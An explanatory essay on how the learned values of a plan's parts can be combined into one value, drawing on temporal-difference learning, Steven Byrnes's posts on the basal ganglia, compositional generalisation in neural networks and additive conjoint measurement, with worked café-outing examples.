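# Valuing a New Plan from the Values of Its Parts: Stored Reward Predictions and How Brains and AI Systems Combine Them

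## The problem: one value for a plan never seen before

People, animals and many AI systems choose what to do partly by estimating how much reward each option will bring, and they learn those estimates from experience. But a plan usually combines familiar elements, such as a place, a person, a movement or a kind of weather, in a way the learner has never experienced. For example, someone deciding whether to walk through the rain to meet a particular friend at a café may have done each of these things often, but never all three together.

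Measurement theorists, students of animal learning, neuroscientists and AI researchers have each asked how the values of a plan's parts can yield one value for the plan. Steven Byrnes stated the problem compactly in 2021. *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, introduced him as a physicist turned researcher on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. His statement uses a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour through reward.

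### Reward, value and prediction error

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome was for the agent. It is positive for food or a won game and negative for pain or a lost game. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or situation. A value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state, an action or a thought. Reward and value often differ. A chess player gets no reward in the middle of a game, but some positions at that stage have much higher value than others because they lead to a win more often.

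A reward prediction is any learned estimate of this kind, whether for a part, a state or a whole plan. A stored value is a reward prediction that the agent looks up in memory instead of working it out each time.

An agent starts with poor predictions and improves them by comparing them with what happens. The best-known method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to a paper by Sutton in 1988. After each step the agent changes the value of the state it has just left:

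$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here V(s) is the stored value of the state the agent has left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it collected on the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this error the agent corrects in each update.

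*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the error with a car journey. A driver expects a trip of 30 minutes. After 10 minutes, the driver estimates that another 35 remain, so the new estimate for the whole trip is 45 minutes and the error is +15. A positive error here means a longer trip than predicted, whereas with reward it would mean a better outcome than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.2, the driver would raise the prediction for the next such trip from 30 minutes to 33. The driver can make this correction while still on the road, because it uses the new estimate instead of the trip's actual length. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo methods, which must wait until an episode ends to compute its total reward.

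The formula updates a state's value only after the agent has visited that state, so in a simple table, an unvisited state keeps its initial value. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it is not clear how to get a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from the value function alone, and the usual remedy is to learn a value for each pair of state and action. An agent that chooses among plans likewise needs a value for every plan it considers, including those it has just thought of.

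### Byrnes's database of reward predictions

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes (2021) set the problem in the brain. The neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, holds most of a person's model of the world, and its frontal lobe handles plans and actions. Beneath it lies a group of structures called the basal ganglia. Their input layer, the striatum, receives signals from all over the brain and especially from the neocortex, according to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*. In Byrnes's picture, the basal ganglia work as a database that stores a reward prediction (strictly, a probability distribution over rewards) for each pattern of activity in the frontal lobe. They correct these predictions by TD learning and use them to strengthen activity with higher predicted reward at the expense of activity with lower predicted reward.

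The link to TD learning comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings in monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s, which Byrnes summarised in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fired in a burst when a monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst moved to the light. If no juice followed the light, firing dropped below its usual level at the time the juice was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague saw that a TD prediction error would behave the same way.

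The match with simple TD learning is imperfect. During training, the burst at the light grows faster than the burst at the juice fades, whereas simple TD learning predicts that the two change together. Some dopamine neurons also fire at unpleasant events. Byrnes added a note in January 2023 that this post has important errors, mostly in how he mapped the scheme onto anatomy. More importantly here, one light predicted one drink in the experiments he describes, so they bear on how the brain learns a single value but leave open how it would combine several.

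Byrnes wrote that a thought consists of many small models that the brain puts together on the spot. The thought "I will put on a sock" includes movements of the hand and foot, a model of how a sock stretches, the expectation of a warmer foot and the idea of finding the sock in the drawer. The person has encountered each of these many times, but nobody has put on this sock in this place with this song in their head before, so the database can't have an entry for the whole thought. Byrnes concluded that the database must have entries for the pieces, and that the brain needs some way of combining them.

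The argument does not fully support that conclusion. It rules out a stored value for the exact whole plan, but not for medium-sized combinations, such as putting on a sock while sitting on the bed, which a person may have met hundreds of times. It also does not rule out a value function that treats similar plans alike without listing their parts. Byrnes described the entire post as "half-baked speculation". In another post of the same year, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, he guessed that the brain's value calculation is "like 99% just a memorized lookup table and 1% calculation", and called that guess highly speculative too. The two posts are consistent if the brain looks up the values of the parts and uses the small remainder of calculation to combine them, though Byrnes did not spell this out.

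*Multi-dimensional rewards* gives two reasons why the result should be one number. First, an agent has to compare the plans it has in mind, and a comparison needs a single scale. Second, the agent has to learn which plans are worth thinking of, and the likelihood that a plan comes to mind is a single quantity. A reader of the post objected that comparing plans requires only a ranking. For instance, one could rank plans by safety and use pleasure only to decide between equally safe plans, without calculating a total. Byrnes agreed, but couldn't think of a practical scheme that differed fundamentally from using a single number.

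He later called that number "valence". In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), he writes that a positive valence keeps a thought in mind and may turn it into action, while a negative one makes the brain discard the thought and look for another. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers reports that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. But Carruthers is writing about the felt goodness or badness of experiences, which Byrnes treats as a different brain signal, so they agree more on the need for a common currency than on what it is.

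### Combining rules

A combining rule is the function that turns the values of the parts into one value for the plan. In the outing example from the beginning, we can assign the café a value of +4, the friend +3 and the rain −5. The alternative, staying at home with a book, is worth +1. Four simple rules give the outing the following values.

| Combining rule | Calculation | Value of the outing | Better choice |
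|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 + 3 − 5 | 2 | café |
| Average | (4 + 3 − 5) ÷ 3 | 0.67 | book |
| Minimum | lowest of 4, 3, −5 | −5 | book |
| Maximum | highest of 4, 3, −5 | 4 | café |

The sum and the average always give the same answer on whether a plan is better or worse than nothing, but they can rank plans differently when the plans have different numbers of parts. In dry weather, going to the café alone is worth 4 under both rules. Adding the friend raises the sum to 7 but lowers the average to 3.5, so an agent that averages would rather go alone, even though it likes the friend. The minimum and the maximum each depend on only one part. Under the maximum, the outing would be worth 4 even if the rain were worth −500.

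The fifth candidate is a product, which fails when values can be negative or zero. Multiplying 4, 3 and −5 gives −60. Adding a second nuisance worth −2 would change this to +120, the highest value of any outing, and any part worth exactly 0 would make the whole product 0. Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are probabilities. Suppose the outing succeeds only if the café is open (probability 0.9), the friend turns up (0.8) and the rain is light enough to walk in (0.5). If these events are independent, the probability of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If they are not, each later factor has to be the probability of that event given the earlier ones. In both cases the product is the probability that the plan works, and the agent still needs to know how much a successful outing is worth.

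In the 2021 post, Byrnes described a range of ways to combine the values of the parts, from taking the minimum ("most conservative") through the average to the maximum ("most aggressive"). With the minimum, a single low-valued part gives the whole plan a low value, which he thought could be useful for safety. He supposed that humans weigh the parts more evenly. His *Valence & Normativity* (2023) proposes that the value of a thought is roughly linear in its pieces. For example, the value of imagining a teddy bear on one's bed would be a weighted average of the values of this bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things, with weights that depend on what one is paying attention to.

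That post describes the rule both as "linearly additive" and as a weighted average. These can lead to different choices, as in the café example, so it matters whether the weights add up to 1 however many pieces a thought has.

Some thoughts also seem to break any linear rule. The thought of avoiding a traffic jam contains the traffic jam, which is bad, yet the thought is pleasant. In a passage that he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes replied that a person who has this thought is mostly picturing the clear road. He added that innate drives can override the learned estimate, and that only the learned estimate is roughly linear. To explain the pleasure of fighting a political enemy, he also suggested that the enemy as a target of indignation is a separate part with a positive value, while the plain idea of the enemy has a negative one. But if a theorist may add a new part whenever the rule gives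 the wrong value, a linear rule will fit any set of preferences. The rule is testable only when something other than the preferences determines the list of parts. Byrnes says that he has not sorted out all the details.

### Contribution and forecast

So far, "the rain is worth −5" has meant that rain lowers the reward of any outing by 5. This is the rain's contribution, the amount a part adds to the reward of the plans that contain it. A learner could also take the rain's value to be how well outings with rain have gone overall. This is the part's forecast, the total reward to expect from a plan when all the learner knows is that it contains that part.

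A part's own contribution and its forecast differ even when a learner gets both right. Suppose the café, the friend and the rain each featured in half of all past outings, independently of one another. An outing with the café then brought 4 from the café itself, 1.5 on average from the friend and −2.5 on average from the rain, so the café's forecast is 3. The same calculation gives 2.5 for the friend and −1.5 for the rain.

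The contributions sum to 2, which is what the outing will bring if the parts do not affect one another. The forecasts sum to 4, because each already includes a share of the other two parts. Averaging the forecasts gives 1.33, which is also wrong. The right method is to start from the average past outing, worth 1, and add the amount by which each forecast differs from it (+2 for the café, +1.5 for the friend and −2.5 for the rain). This gives 2, but only because the parts add up and used to occur independently. Averaging forecasts is plainly right, and adding them plainly wrong, in one case, when every part forecasts the same total. If three parts each forecast 2, the average is 2, while the sum is 6.

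Byrnes used both meanings in 2021. The main text of *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* allows a plan to have good parts and bad parts, which fits treating the values as contributions. In the appendix, he treats them as forecasts. He argued that when there is a single reward, each piece of a thought predicts it either correctly or incorrectly, so conflicting predictions should converge. His best guess was that the brain requires this agreement and cannot hold a piece that predicts high reward and a piece that predicts low reward together in one thought. He connected this with the halo effect, the tendency to let one good or bad feature colour one's view of everything else about a person. *Valence & Normativity* gives an everyday example of this convergence. Someone who keeps switching between "going to the gym keeps my New Year's resolution" and "the gym is loud and cold" may come to find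 the resolution a little less appealing and the noise a little less repellent.

That may be a correct account of what people do, but it doesn't show that they should do it, because two forecasts can disagree and both be right. The forecasts of 3 for the café and −1.5 for rain are both accurate, each for its own set of past outings. If the agent moved both towards the 2 that this outing brings, it would expect too little from the next café without rain and far too much from the next rain without a café, so making forecasts agree is harmless only when the parts nearly always occur together.

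### Three kinds of part

The café, the friend and the rain are all present at the same time. So are the ingredients of a dish, the features of a scene, the pieces of one of Byrnes's thoughts, and the actions that a team carries out at once. When parts occur together like this, an agent has to consider whether one part changes the value of another. For example, a friend who hates cafés would change the value of the café.

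Steps in a sequence raise a different problem. Suppose the outing consists of walking to the café (reward −1), queueing (−1) and drinking the coffee (+6). Each step contributes its reward, so without discounting the plan is worth 4. A TD value is a forecast of all the reward still to come, so it is 4 before the walk, 5 before the queue and 6 before the coffee. Adding these values would give 15, because it counts later rewards more than once. The value at the start is already the value of the whole plan.

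Parts can also be separate rewards. *Multi-dimensional rewards* starts from the idea that total reward usually has several components. A person gets some reward from eating when hungry and some from learning that someone they respect likes them back, and as far as Byrnes could tell, the brain adds these up, along with dozens of others. He proposed that an AI system should learn a separate value for each component, like extra columns in a lookup table, and combine them only when comparing plans. The designers could then see which component made a plan attractive, change its weight, or replace the sum with another function such as the minimum.

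A plan can be divided into parts in more than one way, and the division can change the plan's computed value. Suppose the café's +4 is all taste, the friend's +3 is all company and the rain's −5 is all discomfort, and add a seat by the fire that brings +5 in comfort. If the parts are the things present, the minimum is −5, from the rain. If the parts are the reward components, the totals are 4 for taste, 3 for company and 0 for comfort, so the minimum is 0. The sum is 7 either way, because grouping the same numbers differently doesn't change their total. An agent that values a plan by its minimum would therefore reject the outing under the first division but have no reason to reject it under the second.

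## Why stored values cannot cover every plan

The café outing had three parts, but a fuller description would have more. Suppose it has eight: a place, a companion, a way of getting there, the weather, a time of day, something to eat, a topic of conversation and a coat. With 10 options for each part, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible outings. Trying them all, at one a day, would take about 274,000 years.

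There are only 80 parts. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight slots and 100 ways to fill them, which makes 2,800 pairs of parts from different slots. After 1,000 outings with every slot filled at random, a person will have tried each part about 100 times and each pair about 10 times, but the chance that they have tried any particular outing is only about 1 in 100,000. They can therefore learn values for parts and pairs from experience, but a table with an entry for every possible outing would stay almost empty however much memory they had.

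### Interaction terms

An interaction is the share of a plan's value that depends on two or more parts together and does not belong to any one of them. Any table of values, however irregular, has an exact expansion into a base value, terms for single parts, and interaction terms of growing size:

$$V(x_1,\ldots,x_8)=b+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\cdots+f_{1\ldots 8}(x_1,\ldots,x_8)$$

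Here x₁ is the part in the first slot, x₂ the part in the second, and so on. We fix the terms by taking one option in each slot as a reference, such as the one the person usually picks. The base value b is the value of the outing made up of the reference options. The term f_i is the contribution of the part in slot i, measured as the change in value when only that slot departs from its reference option. The pair term f_ij is the change from swapping both parts, minus the changes from swapping each one alone. Larger terms follow the same pattern, and any term that involves a reference option is zero.

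An additive model keeps only the base value and the single-part terms. With nine non-reference options in each of eight slots, it has 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 free numbers. The 80 parts account for only 72 of these, because raising all ten options in a slot by 1 and lowering the base by 1 leaves every outing's value unchanged.

| Parts in the combination | Number of combinations | Free numbers these terms add | Average encounters with each in 1,000 random outings |
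|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base value) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 80 | 72 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 2,268 | 10 |
| 3 | 56,000 | 40,824 | 1 |
| 4 | 700,000 | 459,270 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 43,046,721 | 0.00001 |

Combinations of five, six and seven parts add the remaining 56 million numbers. The total is exactly 100 million, the same as in the full table, so the expansion saves no storage until the agent drops some terms.

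### Predicting a fourth outing from three

An agent that drops terms assumes something about outings it has not tried. Suppose an outing has two slots, place and company, with two options each. A person has gone to the park alone (worth 1), to the café alone (worth 4) and to the park with a friend (worth 3). With the park alone as the reference, the café adds 3 and the friend adds 2, so an additive model values the café with the friend at 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

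If the friend hates cafés, that outing might really be worth 2. The interaction is then

$$I = V_{\text{café, friend}} - V_{\text{café, alone}} - V_{\text{park, friend}} + V_{\text{park, alone}} = 2 - 4 - 3 + 1 = -4$$

The three earlier outings are equally compatible with an interaction, I, of −4, 0 or +10. Repeating them a thousand times would give more precise estimates of their own values but no information about I. They determine the fourth value only if I is zero or the person has other evidence about I, such as how this friend behaved in other cafés.

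The same reasoning applies to pairs of parts. An agent that has met every pair in a new plan, but never the whole plan, can still value it correctly if there are no interactions among three or more parts. For the eight-slot outings, it would need 2,341 numbers instead of 73, still a tiny fraction of 100 million.

### Byrnes's inference

Stored values for every part and every pair of parts would number only 2,880, and a person would have met each part and pair several times within a few years of daily outings. These numbers do not support Byrnes's claim in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* that the brain's stored values must belong to single parts.

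Whether a plan is new depends on how finely one describes it. The song in the head of Byrnes's sock-wearer, for example, presumably doesn't affect how warm the sock is. If only three of the eight slots affect the reward of an outing, an agent that ignores the other five needs only 1,000 stored values to cover every outing it can distinguish. After 1,000 random outings, it would have met about 63 percent of those distinguishable outings. But the agent has to identify which slots it can ignore, and a slot that never mattered before may matter in a new plan.

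An agent could also evaluate a plan without stored values for its parts, by retrieving memories of similar occasions, simulating what the plan would lead to, or passing the whole plan to a trained network. Each method needs its own assumption about combinations the agent has not encountered.

### Retrieval of similar cases

*Mixing memory and desire*, by Wang, Feng and Bornstein, reviews a method called memory sampling. When the agent has to choose, it recalls individual past experiences and averages the rewards they brought, instead of keeping a running value for each option. It is more likely to recall experiences that resemble the present situation. The method gives usable estimates after a few experiences, when a running average would still be unreliable.

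There is some evidence that people do this. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, participants repeatedly chose among options whose values they learned from feedback, and each trial showed a unique picture of an everyday object. When the experimenters later showed one of these pictures in a memory test, the participant's next choice shifted according to what they had chosen on the original trial and the reward it had brought. This is hard to explain if people consult only a running average. But the options were familiar, so the experiment doesn't show how people use memories to value a new combination.

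An agent that values a new combination by pure retrieval assumes that similar plans bring similar rewards. Going to the café with the friend shares one part with each of two past outings, the café alone and the park with the friend. If the agent recalls these two equally often and never recalls the park alone, it values the new outing at 3.5, while the additive model gives 6. Because pure retrieval averages past rewards, it never values a new plan above the best experience recalled, even if two good parts would add up. The value also depends on how similarity is measured, and a measure that counts shared parts will miss the one detail that ruins the plan.

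### Simulation of consequences

A person may be able to work out the value of something that has never brought them a reward. *Integrating memories to guide decisions* (Shohamy and Daw, 2015) discusses a task in which participants first learn that a blue square goes with a grey circle, and then that the grey circle brings money. Participants often prefer the blue square to an equally familiar yellow one, although the blue square has never brought them money.

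They may link the two memories when they make the choice, or earlier. Brain-imaging studies found that some people reactivate their memory of the first picture while learning that the second brings money, and that this reactivation is correlated with their later preference. Shohamy and Daw point out that the brain cannot prepare every option in this way. They think the brain has to compute the value of a truly new dish, such as "tea jelly", at the time of the decision.

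Brain imaging also suggests that people who evaluate tea jelly for the first time draw on separate memories of tea and jelly. This fits Byrnes's picture, in which the brain looks up a value for each part, but it also fits simulation, since a person would need to think of both tea and jelly to imagine how the mixture tastes.

Simulation depends on the rules for each step still holding when the steps are rearranged. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) tests this assumption in a simple grid world. Its system, NEO, explains a change in the grid as a sequence of reusable actions. In the hardest setting, it scored 0.933 on new combinations of actions and 0.845 on sequences of unfamiliar length. A baseline that compressed the whole explanation into a single vector scored 0.983 on familiar material, but its score fell sharply on new combinations.

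NEO had to explain and reproduce changes, not value them. An agent that correctly predicts wet shoes, good coffee and an irritated friend still needs a single value for this outcome, which may be as new as the plan. Simulation solves the problem completely only if the agent can calculate the reward of any outcome directly, as a chess program can when it reaches checkmate.

### Networks that read the whole plan

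The last option is to train a neural network that takes a description of the whole plan and returns a value. The network can represent a wide range of combining rules, so no one has to specify one. But training constrains its output only for the plans it was trained on, and its output for other plans depends on how its design and training method generalize from those examples.

Early theoretical results favour additive models. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proved that models of the form f(x) = Σ f_i(x_i) can extrapolate to new combinations of features when each feature, taken alone, has much the same distribution in training and testing, even if the combinations differ greatly. Each f_i may be any function, including a nonlinear one, of its own feature or group of features. Even a two-layer network has no such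 guarantee without further assumptions.

Dong and Ma's theorem requires the covariance of the features to be well-conditioned, which roughly means that each feature must vary enough independently of the others in the training data for their effects to be separated. If the friend came along on every café visit and never to the park, one could not tell from the data how much of the pleasure came from the coffee. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised. An additive model also cannot represent the friend's dislike of cafés unless it treats friend and café as one group, and then the training data must include that pair.

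#### What kernel models do with a new pair

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models without an additive design. These models value a new input by a weighted sum over the training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to the input. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models under some conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

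Suppose a plan has two parts. If the pair is new, each training example shares the first part, the second part or neither. The examples that share the first part contribute a total that depends only on that part, and those that share the second contribute a total that depends only on the second. All the examples together contribute a constant. The model's output for a new pair is therefore that constant plus one value for each part, even though nobody built addition into the model. For pairs it was trained on, the model can add a further term specific to the pair, so it can fit any training data, including data in which the effect of one part often depends on the other.

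With three or more parts, the model also uses every smaller combination that appeared in training. If the training data include the café with the friend in sunshine, the model can apply what it learned about the café and the friend together to a rainy day. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "conjunction-wise additivity". It amounts to keeping every term in the expansion that has an example in the training data and setting the others to zero.

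#### Memorisation and shortcuts

Such a model can be wrong even when the true values add up perfectly. In one of their examples, each part has a value between −4 and 4, and the training set contains only pairs in which at least one part is worth 0. The model learns these exactly, but it stores some of each total in the term for the pair. When the pair is new, that share is missing. For tasks of this type, the model multiplies the true sum by

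$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where p is the number of values that the training set pairs with all the others, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each part separately. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is two thirds. With p = 4 it rises to eight ninths, and it reaches 1 when the representation does not encode pairs at all (S = 0.5).

This shrinkage does not change the ranking among new plans, but it can change the choice between a new plan and a familiar one. At m = 2/3, a new pair whose parts are worth 3 and 2 gets a value of 3.33 instead of 5, so the model ranks it below a familiar pair worth 4. The model also underestimates how bad a bad new plan is. Lippl and Stachenfeld also proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, a common type of network with random weights encodes only complete combinations. Such a network works as a look-up table, so it cannot value a new plan from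 the values of its parts.

They then trained three kinds of image network to add the values of two pictures, such as handwritten digits. All three shrank their outputs for new pairs, and larger training sets reduced the effect. In a harder task, a context determined which of two features gave the right category. When the training set left out every case where the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1, the context alone predicted two thirds of the remaining answers. The networks relied on the context and did worse than chance on the left-out cases. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, and they expect other ways of learning could escape some of these limits.

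#### Results from 2026

More recent studies use "combinatorial generalisation" in several senses, and *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition. Some studies test new combinations of features in the same objects and others test new combinations of objects, so a good score on one kind of test does not predict a good score on the other.

Representing information as separate parts does not seem to be enough for a network to handle new combinations of those parts well. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds consistent evidence that networks encode information as separate parts, but cites many studies in which they handle new combinations poorly. For example, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. One possible explanation is that a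 network develops its part-by-part encoding only for the combinations in its training data.

The network's design can help. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes a component that explicitly binds together the properties of each object. It generalised better than existing components, particularly where the properties interact. No design can recover an interaction if the data contain no information about it, so any such advantage must come from regularities that the new combinations share with the old ones.

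The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) trained simple networks in artificial worlds where two relations always combine to make a third, as a step east and a step north combine to make a step north-east. This rule was additive and the networks could represent it, but the training facts did not connect the third relation to the other two. After Rydel added one linking fact and trained for 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers answered 77, 100 and 100 percent of the unseen combinations correctly. With the same extra training but no linking fact, they answered 11, 3 and 3 percent correctly.

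Someone who has only been to the park alone and to the café with a friend cannot tell how much of the difference in value comes from the place and how much from the friend, however often they repeat both outings. If the values of the place and the company add together, a single visit to the café alone is enough to separate them. The person can then also work out the value of going to the park with the friend.

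#### Recovering interactions from single parts

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) presents a method that tries to predict the effects of combined interventions when those effects do not simply add up. It assumes that interventions shift a set of hidden variables and that these shifts add, even if the measured effects do not. It shows that a model can then uniquely predict the effects of unseen interventions that are linear combinations of observed ones. The method can identify the observed shifts without assuming additivity, but the proof for new interventions depends on it.

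Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, estimate interactions even from data in which only one factor varies at a time. They can do this because they use the whole spread of outcomes, whereas the example of the fourth outing used only one number for each outing. In their model, part of the outcome has the form g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise), where g is a curved function. The noise is added before g is applied, so it pushes the input of g beyond the range that a single factor would reach. They can then infer the shape of g, and with it the effect of moving both factors at once, from how the spread of outcomes changes between settings. An agent that stores a probability distribution for each part, as Byrnes supposes the brain does, would have some of the information that such a method needs.

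They tested the method on eight tasks that required predicting how well a network would perform with new combinations of five training settings. The model had 39 examples per task, each with only one setting changed from its midpoint. An additive network had a lower error than an ordinary network on seven of the eight tasks, and the new method had the lowest error of all on seven. They also tested six real datasets, such as bicycle rentals and aircraft wing noise, using three training-set sizes for each. The additive network did much worse on these, beating the ordinary one in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The new method had the lowest average error in all 18.

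The additive network performed poorly on real data, which suggests that interactions mattered there, though the training examples in these datasets also varied slightly in several factors at once. The new method depends on assumptions about where the noise enters and how it affects the outcome, and the neural network that implements it does not enforce all of them. Šola and colleagues also note that it is hard to tell from single-factor data whether the number of interaction terms was well chosen, and they recommend checking this on new combinations.

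## When the values of the parts can be added

Suppose the person going to the café with a friend in the rain also brings an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance, so on a dry day it is worth −1. On a rainy day it keeps the person dry, so it is worth 5 more, or +4. The separate values (café +4, friend +3, rain −5, umbrella −1) sum to 1, but the outing is worth 6.

The wrong total also leads to a wrong decision. Without the umbrella the sum is 2, so an agent that adds would leave the umbrella at home in the rain. These are the true values of going to the café with the friend:

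| | Without umbrella | With umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 | 6 |
| Rain | 2 | 6 |

No other stored value for the umbrella would fix this. An additive model has to give the umbrella the same effect in both rows, but its actual effect is −1 in one row and +4 in the other. An agent could store the average effect over all kinds of weather, which is −1 + 5p, where p is the share of rainy days. The umbrella would then be worth −0.5 where it rains one day in ten and +1.5 where it rains every other day. This average depends on the climate, so it would become wrong if the agent moved to a place with more or less rain. Even in the drier place, −0.5 is wrong by 0.5 on dry days and by 4.5 on rainy days, when the umbrella is useful.

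### Preferential independence

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists and psychologists worked out which preferences a sum can represent. Their basic condition is preferential independence. A group of parts is preferentially independent of the other parts if the agent's ranking of the options for that group stays the same whatever the other parts are. The umbrella violates this condition because the agent prefers to have it in rain but not in dry weather. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) mentions a standard example from AI research, a diner whose choice between red and white wine depends on the main course.

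When the group contains two parts, the condition also covers trade-offs between them, and a preference can violate it without a reversal as obvious as the diner's. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a case from Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a holding company for engineering consultancies. The company wanted to put numbers on its goals, and Keeney and a vice-president of one of its firms considered splitting the goal of higher base pay into three goals, for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. They asked how much retained profit the company should give up to raise the candidates' pay, and found that the answer depended on the more senior groups' raises. If those were large, it seemed reasonable to give up more profit so that the candidates could have comparable raises. The values of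 the three raises therefore can't simply be added, even though more pay is better for every group.

The economist Gerard Debreu showed when preferential independence is enough. Suppose that at least three parts affect the agent's ranking of plans, that the ranking is continuous (tiny changes to a plan never cause a jump in preference), and that every group of parts is preferentially independent of the rest. Then there is a function for each part such that the agent always prefers the plan with the higher sum:

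$$V(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

Each f_i can have any shape. At Woodward-Clyde, one part was the staff's average level of education, counting a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. Its value rose to a peak and then fell, because the company did not want everyone to have a doctorate. The planning committee had put the peak at 2.25. Keeney found this rather high, because if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate to reach that average. Values can still be added when a curve has a peak, as long as the peak stays in the same place when the other parts change.

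The result appeared in Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, online 2013), and it can be shown on a graph with one part on each axis. Each curve on the graph connects all the combinations that the agent likes equally. If the values add, plotting f₁ and f₂ instead of the original quantities turns every curve into a straight line, because f₁ + f₂ is constant along it. The vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the former curves are then three families of parallel straight lines. Debreu based his results on a theorem about when three families of curves can be given this form. G. Thomsen had first proved the theorem under stricter assumptions.

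### Double cancellation

With only two parts, preferential independence says too little. Suppose someone ranks nine outings from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Alone | With a neighbour | With a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Library | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Café | 5 | 7 | 9 |

This person always prefers the café to the library and the library to the park, whoever comes along. They always prefer the friend to the neighbour and the neighbour to going alone, wherever they go. Place and company are therefore preferentially independent of each other, but no set of values for the three places and the three kinds of company gives totals that match this ranking.

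To see why, let f be the value of a place and g the value of company. The park with the neighbour (3) beats the library alone (2), and the library with the friend (8) beats the café with the neighbour (7). If the values add, this means

$$f(\text{park})+g(\text{neighbour})>f(\text{library})+g(\text{alone})$$
$$f(\text{library})+g(\text{friend})>f(\text{café})+g(\text{neighbour})$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling the library and the neighbour, which appear on both sides, leaves

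$$f(\text{park})+g(\text{friend})>f(\text{café})+g(\text{alone})$$

But the person ranks the park with the friend (4) below the café alone (5). The requirement that the last line follow from the other two is called double cancellation. A single failure of this test proves that the values don't add. Passing it doesn't prove that they do, because a small table can pass and still fail a longer chain of comparisons of the same kind.

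Double cancellation comes from the theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. They showed that the order of the combinations can be enough to establish an interval scale for each part, without a physical process of addition. Like degrees Celsius, such a scale has an arbitrary unit and zero. *Fundamental Measurement* contrasts their work with an older view, which Campbell stated in 1920, that people can measure a property perfectly only if they can find a physical way to add it. Weights and lengths can be added physically, for example by laying two rods end to end, but the pleasure of a café and the pleasure of a friend cannot.

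### Rankings and amounts of reward

These theorems start from a ranking, whereas reward predictions are amounts, and a ranking can be additive even when the amounts are not. In the outings example, the park alone is worth 1, the café alone 4 and the park with the friend 3. If the café with the friend is worth 12, the additive prediction of 6 is too low. But 12 is 4 × 3, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. An agent that stored the logarithms (0 for the park alone, 1.39 for the café, 1.10 for the friend) could therefore add them and rank all four outings correctly.

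The logarithms stop working when the agent is unsure what will happen. Suppose it can choose between two coin tosses. The first leads to either the café with the friend or the park alone, and the second leads to either the café alone or the park with the friend. The average logarithm is 1.24 for both, so the agent would be indifferent if it compared average logarithms, even though the average reward is 6.5 for the first toss and 3.5 for the second.

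A learner of reward predictions always deals with uncertainty, because its predictions are averages over outcomes that vary from one occasion to the next. It therefore needs a stronger condition than one that only lets it rank outcomes known for sure by adding values. In 1972, Woodward-Clyde's planning committee had assumed a weighted sum. Keeney found four weaknesses, one of which was that the sum could rank such outcomes but was not suitable for policies with uncertain consequences. Another was that the committee had chosen the weights without considering how far each part could vary. For example, calling the friend "twice as important as the café" means nothing without knowing which friends and cafés are available.

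### Additive independence

The stronger condition, which Peter Fishburn studied in the 1960s, is additive independence. The parts are additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two gambles (probability distributions over outcomes) that give each part the same probabilities. The agent may care how likely each part is, but not which parts occur together. The condition holds if and only if the agent's utility, the number whose average it maximises, is a sum of one function per part.

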